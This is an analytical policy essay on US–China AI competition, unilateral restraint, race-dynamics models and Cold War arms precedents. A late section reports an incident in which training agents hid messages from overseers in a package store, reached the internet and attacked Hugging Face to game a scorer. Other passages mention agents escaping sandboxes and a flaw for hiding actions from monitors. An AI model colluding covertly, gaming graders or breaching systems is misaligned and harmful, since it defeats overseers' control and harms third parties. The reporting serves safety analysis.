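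The darkest view is that China would sign an agreement and cheat. There is no agreement yet to cheat on, so it rests on incentives. Suppose cheating at a fraction *f* of normal speed during a pause of *d* months gains China *f* × *d* months if nobody notices. If America finds out, with probability *p*, suppose it retaliates in ways that cost China *c* months, for example by cutting off more chips. Cheating then pays on average if

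(1 − *p*) × *f* × *d* > *p* × *c*

If a one-year pause carries a six-month penalty for cheating, China gains by cheating at a quarter of full speed only if the chance of detection is below one in three. In a ten-year pause with the same penalty, China gains by cheating at a twentieth of full speed if the chance of detection is below one in two, and slow cheating is harder to detect. The same calculation applies to an American company, and Chinese negotiators presumably know this.

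| Reading | What would support it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to superintelligence | The state pools chips in one project, or orders laboratories to stop publishing their best models | Neither, in public |
| Following and concentrating on use | Deployment targets get priority, and Beijing accepts rules on incidents but not on speed | Mostly this |
| Would slow if America did | Beijing accepts a specific limit on condition that America does too, and laboratories with plenty of chips also slow down | Nobody has made the offer |
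| Would agree and cheat | Beijing signs but refuses inspections, or inspectors find undeclared training | No agreement exists |

A small, specific offer would test these readings better than more speeches would. Washington could propose that both countries report every case in which an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks an outside system. A Chinese refusal would be evidence against reciprocity, since Chinese experts have asked for something very similar. Acceptance would be weaker evidence for it, because reporting incidents would barely slow AI development. Washington would learn much more from an agreement to let inspectors into a few large data centres.

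Outsiders could now verify mainly the limits on what leaves the laboratory. Anyone can see whether a company has released an open-weight model, and can test it. Each country could check some of the other's incident reports, at least when the victim is a third party with its own records. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a very large data centre, and governments can roughly estimate how many advanced chips a country has, but none of this shows whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Verifying limits on training runs, automated research and unreleased models would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit the other's.

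## What the United States gains from restraint if China does not follow

As long as American inspectors can't enter Chinese data centres, the United States may have to decide on restraint without knowing whether China has joined in. It would still get the benefits that come from changes to American models and laboratories, though other benefits depend on somebody else responding.

### Benefits that need no answer from Beijing

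A laboratory that tests its models properly and contains its agents will have fewer accidents, whatever Chinese laboratories do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese AI each have an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.8 per cent. Halving only the American risk lowers it to 5.9 per cent, and halving both risks lowers it to 4 per cent. The United States would get about half of the joint benefit by acting alone. It would lose that benefit if its restraint raised the Chinese risk by 2 percentage points, for example by letting a more careless laboratory take the lead.

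Safeguards on American models also hinder criminals, but only until an equally capable model without safeguards is available. Chinese open-weight models are perhaps six to eight months behind, so American caution gives defenders about that long to prepare. This is plenty of time to patch a software flaw but not much to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

The third benefit is a lower risk of a harsh reaction to a disaster. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the effect of the 11 September 2001 attacks on aviation, and says even a small AI disaster, such as terrorists using AI to make a handful of people sick, could cause a damaging panic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that leads Congress to halt development for six months. The expected delay is 18 days, and a rule that halved the chance would save nine of them. That is more than the three to six days lost to a 2 per cent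 rise in training costs. If China would keep developing AI during an American halt, preventing the accident is worth even more.

### Benefits that depend on others

Restraint can also signal good faith, set a standard for others to copy, or help cautious officials abroad. It works as a signal only if the other government can see it and believes that the United States is giving something up. Astral Codex Ten points out that China has its own debate about whether it can pursue safety without losing the race. American talk of dominance reportedly made work harder for Chinese supporters of safety in 2025, and American caution might make it easier.

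The spread of standards is the gain with the best evidence. Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top." He says that when a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic risk in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that the frameworks became a basis for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

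But lawmakers and Anthropic's rivals mostly copied the parts that were easy to adopt. The pressure to copy is also strongest between companies that compete for the same staff and customers, so it is weaker between a company in San Francisco and one in Hangzhou than between two in San Francisco.

### Two Cold War precedents

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on Soviet action. This seemed to work at first, because in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then expanded its secret programme, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague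 and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The R Street Institute used this history to warn against one country stopping AI on its own. The history is a good reason not to rely on a signed treaty, but it doesn't show that Nixon was wrong. His government had concluded that biological weapons were unpredictable and that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. The United States kept its nuclear deterrent, and there is no clear case of Moscow gaining a military or diplomatic advantage from its secret weapons. The Soviet programme did make the world more dangerous, but it isn't clear that an American one would have reduced the danger.

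President George H. W. Bush got a better response in 1991. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He also named the similar steps he wanted Moscow to take. Mikhail Gorbachev announced comparable measures eight days later, and the two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

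The United States again lost little. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so the short-range weapons in Germany no longer had an army to stop, and Bush kept the long-range missiles that deterred an attack. But nobody inspected the withdrawals, and Russia still has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States.

Moscow's own interests explain much of the difference. In 1991, weeks after a failed coup, Gorbachev had good reason to fear losing control of warheads scattered across republics that were breaking away, so giving them up could make him safer. The Soviet officials behind Biopreparat thought their biological weapons were useful and easy to hide. Nixon's restraint was real, but it failed to convince officials such as Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected and said he had assumed that the Americans were still running a secret programme too.

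AI is like biological weapons in that a government could hide much of the work, and outsiders can't easily tell forbidden research from permitted research. It is also like the loose warheads of 1991 in that both countries could lose control of what they have built. But Chinese leaders don't appear to fear their own laboratories as much as Gorbachev feared the collapse of his state.

Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own advisers thought were of little use, whereas many of the people who want to restrain frontier AI think it is the most valuable technology in the world. Bush could also have put his warheads back on ships, but a country can't get back months of lost research. The two cases are therefore much better evidence for unilateral steps that give up little, preferably with a specific request attached, than for an open-ended stop.

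### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2026 two American companies restrained themselves while their Chinese rivals carried on. But earlier that year, on 24 February, Anthropic had dropped a promise, made in 2023, not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if it had to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying unilateral commitments made no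 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This applies Rounds's argument to all of Anthropic's competitors, most of which are American.

Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, so the change isn't evidence that restraint had hurt it. In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) says it introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It expected the next levels to be much harder, and cited RAND's view that protection against the top-priority operations of the best state hackers was "currently not possible".

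Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also hold back if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it can't. The first promise is very close to Amodei's later advice that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead.

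Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its standards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent protections. They also think the threat of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. But an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the risk seriously, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that breaking promises people had relied on made later coordination harder, both between laboratories and with governments.

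### The pauses

Anthropic was still developing at full speed five months after dropping its promise, and so was OpenAI. Then agents began escaping from their tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. A second pause followed in September, and on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

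| Company | What it held back | How long | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos models | February to June | Released a model of the same class in June |
| OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks, announced in August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Successor on sale |
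| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Since November, with no end date | No announced restart |

The clearest benefit came from OpenAI's pause in September. During the pause, teams of the company's own agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made fixes before it resumed training, which made everyone safer without any response from China.

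Some of this work doesn't need a pause. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups have not verified the fixes.

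The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, while Alexander's high estimate was that a 2 per cent rise in training costs would cause a delay of six days. Each pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and nobody can say which rule would have prevented the incidents. Still, a company does not gain on China if it avoids a week of safety work and then loses several weeks to an accident.

### How much Anthropic gave up

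Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of his estimate of the lead over China. A company that slows down alone therefore risks its own position among American developers much more than it risks the country's lead over China.

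Outsiders have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the disclosure a more credible signal to Beijing than a blog post, but much less credible than an independent inspection.

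Anthropic has also begun a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. How much a wait delays research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster (an illustrative figure), a 14-day wait delays it by little more than a day, and a 90-day wait by about eight days.

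The benefit may be just as small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He wants to stop the car and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. If he is right about the danger, unilateral steps this small are not enough. But America also gives up very little by taking them, so China's refusal to copy them is a poor reason to abandon them.

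### The gap before and after

The gap seems to have stayed about the same. Epoch AI's average before the pauses was seven months, and its autumn estimate for Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was six to seven.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the better-known Artificial Analysis index. A sceptic could cite a more alarming result from the little-known Respan Index. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile ZeroHedge article, says the same Chinese model came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on that index.

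The pauses could not have shown up in any of these figures. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a delay of 11 days would lower it by about 0.4 points and a delay of six weeks by about 1.6. Epoch AI's range for a single model, Qwen3-Max, is more than 13 points wide. Indexes also measure only finished models, and Anthropic hasn't started training the one it postponed. That autumn, American companies improved their defences against distillation and Washington tightened the rules on rented chips. These changes could have widened the gap even if the pauses narrowed it.

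The United States as a whole didn't slow down either. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped for months, Google alone might have kept the national lead. That would protect the country from China, but the same possibility is why Anthropic said in February that it couldn't promise to stop alone.

The pauses are an equally poor test of whether China would reciprocate, because nobody asked it to, whereas Bush had named the steps he wanted Moscow to take.

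### What has resumed

OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users and developers at a price 20 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore kept that version from the public but did not end development of the Astra models.

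Anthropic also kept selling new models after calling for a slowdown. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and a restricted Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Later that month it paused general releases, and it will not resume them until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic is due to begin pretraining the next Claude in January, but Amodei says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment by then. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

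## Whether a Chinese lead or an unsafe race is the greater danger

A six-week delay gives China so little that hardly anyone needs to decide whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an AI catastrophe, but with a year's delay people would have to. The answer depends on how much a lead of several months matters and how much more dangerous AI becomes when countries compete to build it.

### What a few months are worth

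A lead of a few months matters most if the race has a finish line. The most likely one is recursive self-improvement, because the first country to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes what would make such a lead militarily decisive. AI would have to improve extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, since rivals could otherwise keep up or see the danger coming and interfere. It would also have to break nuclear deterrence, so that the other side could no longer threaten to strike back.

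William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think the world will likely make a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody slows down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. That would be a large advantage, but armed forces often fight with equipment much older than five years, and a five-year lead wouldn't obviously stop a submarine from launching its missiles.

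Some analysts worry that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A lead of a few months is therefore decisive only if several uncertain things happen together before the follower can react, which is possible but unproven.

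Anthropic wants a long American lead but doesn't think the race has a finish line. It describes an ongoing contest on four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how widely the country uses them, how widely it sells them abroad, and whether it stays politically stable as AI changes the economy. Prasad and Welch also see no finish line, but they stress industrial capacity. During the Second World War, America's large car industry helped the country produce tanks and planes.

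The value of a lead depends on what the leading country does with it. Anthropic says that the developers of the Firefox browser used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If American companies get such a model six months before Chinese hackers do, they can repair a great deal of software, but the lead is worth much less if they don't make those repairs.

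### Better models or wider use

A country with slightly worse models can gain more from AI if it uses them more widely. Suppose one country's AI is used by a fifth of its firms and raises their output by 10 per cent. A second country's AI raises output by only 8 per cent, but half of its firms use it. If the firms are all the same size, total output rises by 2 per cent in the first country and 4 per cent in the second.

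China would like to be the second country. Its AI+ Initiative aims to put AI agents and devices almost everywhere by 2030, and Anthropic says Beijing also gives high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. China has cheap and abundant electricity. Its army is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

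These are good reasons to take Chinese deployment seriously, but they are mostly purchases and plans, including targets for 2030, and they don't show that China is already ahead. Anthropic gives no figures for AI use in Chinese factories or for the number of robots, and it says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones.

Deployment also takes chips, which China is short of, so its best chance is probably in uses where a small model is enough, such as sorting parcels with robots. It is much worse placed for work that needs thousands of copies of a large model, such as automated AI research.

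If the contest with China depends on how widely each country uses AI, slowing frontier development would set America back less than it seems, because American hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing models during a pause in training. A pause would set America back most if the first country to reach some level of capability wins, but an uncontrolled AI would also do the most harm in that case.

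### How bad a Chinese lead would be

Anthropic's strongest evidence is about repression. In Xinjiang, the Chinese security services have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control people on a scale that human police could not manage alone. China has sold similar technology to other autocratic governments. Better AI would make this kind of repression cheaper and more thorough.

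The Chinese government can probably watch its own citizens with a model six months behind the frontier, and China already has such models. American laboratories would not prevent this surveillance by staying ahead, so most of the harm from domestic repression should be left out when comparing the two dangers.

The harms that do depend on a lead are mainly military. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks. It also expects advanced AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI grows into a lead in other fields. If China led, its laboratories might also be careless about safety. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

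Bauschard suggests asking whether any supposed lead helps attackers or defenders, works outside a benchmark, can be countered by the other side, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next model release. He would worry, for example, about a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure if American systems couldn't detect the attack, counter it or recover from it.

A short lead in general model quality would fail several of these tests, especially while the United States still had most of the world's AI chips, but a lasting lead in cyberattack capability might pass them all. "A Chinese lead" can mean either, and opponents of restraint often describe the lasting one when the restraint in question would produce at most the short one.

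The risk of war doesn't settle which danger is greater either. Prasad and Welch worry about what a brief Chinese lead would mean for Taiwan, while Bauschard worries about an overwhelming American lead. Both arguments assume that leaders take risks when they expect their position to get worse, so both are arguments against sudden shifts in either country's favor.

AI makes it harder to judge who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. One might not know that the other had already hacked its weapons.

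### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of how competition leads developers to take risks. It works like this:

1. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
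3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*.

The number *e* measures the teams' enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

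The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it now faces an extra *ε* chance of disaster. It keeps cutting safety until the gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*. That happens at

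*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

The paper's formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
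|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, more teams make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", the race is surprisingly safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This complicates any agreement, because inspectors would tell each side how the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust.

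When everybody's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between competitors, *e*, up to complete safety. This supports Amodei's view that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and an American campaign to lengthen the lead could easily increase the enmity.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. When *µ* is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the least capable to the most capable. If *µ* were 2, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would choose complete safety even at full enmity. The model also assumes that the race has a finish line and a single winner, and that precautions only slow a team down, though real security measures can protect a lead from theft. The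 model gives a good reason to expect competition to reduce safety, but it can't show by how much.

The United States has at least five frontier developers, so a race among them would reduce safety even if China had no AI laboratories. A rule that binds all of them could ease the pressure from this domestic race without China's cooperation.

### Does the race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary, but argue that these same assumptions make it a terrible idea. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race under these conditions would create three dangers.

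The first danger is war. If an American project would soon leave China defenceless, China has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished, with hackers or conventional weapons if not nuclear ones. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because China may attack if its spies can't get into the project, and it keeps pace if they can.

The second danger is that the winner of the race loses control of its AI. An AI that can defeat the world's armies can also defeat the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve very quickly to be decisive, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that whoever commands such a system inside the United States could use their decisive advantage over the rest of the country to end American democracy.

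Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does.

We can use these numbers to work out how much trust a country needs. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But they chose the 10 for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would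 hold back.

One reply is that a trust dilemma is only one of the possibilities. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a follower who each choose to race or pause. The result depends on the gap between them, the value of winning, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. They find four possible outcomes:

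| Outcome | What the countries do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think losing control would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will race |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the two are nearly level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The follower fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake |

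A joint pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Near parity is the worst position, which is another argument for a clear American lead. But Subversion is what Rounds feared in 2023, and in the model it can happen when both governments behave rationally.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, they say when a pause would fail as well as when it would work.

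Another reply is to reject the first assumption. Anthropic, like Prasad and Welch, wants a lasting lead in an open-ended contest, and much of Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't apply to that goal. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument works best against the claim that America must reach superintelligence first because the winner takes everything.

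Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because American companies are automating their research and building the most advanced models for ordinary customers, in data centres that also serve those customers.

The paper also does not support the United States stopping alone, because in a trust dilemma, a country that is sure the other will race should race too. It argues for a serious offer to China, which Washington has not made.

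### The attack on Hugging Face

The models of racing are based on the assumption that competition makes developers careless. In July 2026 a leading developer lost control of some of its agents, and two reports from 26 August describe the incident in detail.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately during training began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages in May. They also used the store to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know how significant the activity was. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

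In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Agents soon found a way to work out the codes without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would check their records and reject the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its scorer did not make this check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

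Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated separately. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical and joined anyway. OpenAI found some that refused.

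OpenAI blames training that had rewarded cheating, and admits it had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. If its monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this way. These safeguards already existed, and using them would surely have been less disruptive than the pauses that followed.

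Neither report names competition as a cause. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective or how the company handled the incident. Redwood Research warns that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI resumed testing within days of an incident it did not fully understand. That could be a sign of haste or of ordinary bad communication between teams. To blame competition, we would need evidence that OpenAI skipped monitoring or ignored warnings to save time. Even then, the pressure might have come from Anthropic or Google instead of China.

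The incident does show that a company can be months ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still lose control of its agents. It also makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last warning we get. But agents that break into a company are still far from being able to overpower a country, and the incident doesn't show how likely they are to reach that point.

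### The break-even point

Everyone who takes a side on restraint is implicitly comparing two products. If restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *b* points, it does more good than harm when

*a* × (harm of a catastrophe) > *b* × (harm of a Chinese lead)

Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 10. Restraint is the better choice only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. If *b* were also 2, a catastrophe would only have to be worse than a Chinese lead. If *a* were 0.1 and *b* were 10, it would have to be more than 100 times as bad.

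In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. A government that cares only about its own survival might count human extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad, and so choose to race. It would hold back if it thought extinction was more than twice as bad as Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was far worse than that. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

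This ratio of harms is closely related to enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A government that thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.2. If both governments thought this, the chance of disaster with two teams and public capabilities would fall from 67 per cent to 19 per cent. Convincing Beijing and Washington that an accident would be much worse than second place could therefore make the race safer even if neither stopped.

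The simple comparison omits the possibility that a Chinese leader might be more likely to cause a catastrophe than an American one. Suppose the difference is 10 percentage points. A 10-point rise in the chance of a Chinese lead then adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe, which cancels half of the 2-point benefit. For restraint to be worthwhile, a catastrophe would have to be more than ten times as bad as the other harms of a Chinese lead. If the difference were 20 points, the whole benefit would disappear. Chinese laboratories' weaker safeguards suggest that there is some difference, but the attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to assume that it is large.

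People who disagree about restraint mostly disagree about particular numbers in this comparison:

| Position | Number in dispute | What they think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Close to zero, because the risk is mostly imaginary |
| Bessent | Harm of a Chinese lead | So large that "nothing else would matter" |
| Amodei | Rise in the chance of a Chinese lead | Small, if America slows down by no more than its lead |
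| Supporters of a mutual pause | Rise in the chance of a Chinese lead | Close to zero, if China verifiably stops too |
| Bauschard | Harm of a Chinese lead | Unproven, unless the lead is specific, usable and lasting |
| Rendall and colleagues | Harm of a catastrophe | Possibly the end of humanity |

People who all fear China can reach opposite conclusions for the reasons in the first three rows. Amodei, for example, shares Bessent's fear but thinks limited pacing hardly makes a Chinese lead more likely.

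The trade-off also depends on the kind of restraint. To use invented figures, a reporting rule that delays AI development by a few days might lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by the same amount. The rule would then be worthwhile if a catastrophe were worse than a Chinese lead. A two-year stop by America alone might lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 50, so it would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe were more than ten times as bad. Somebody could therefore reasonably support the rule and oppose the stop without changing their mind about either danger.
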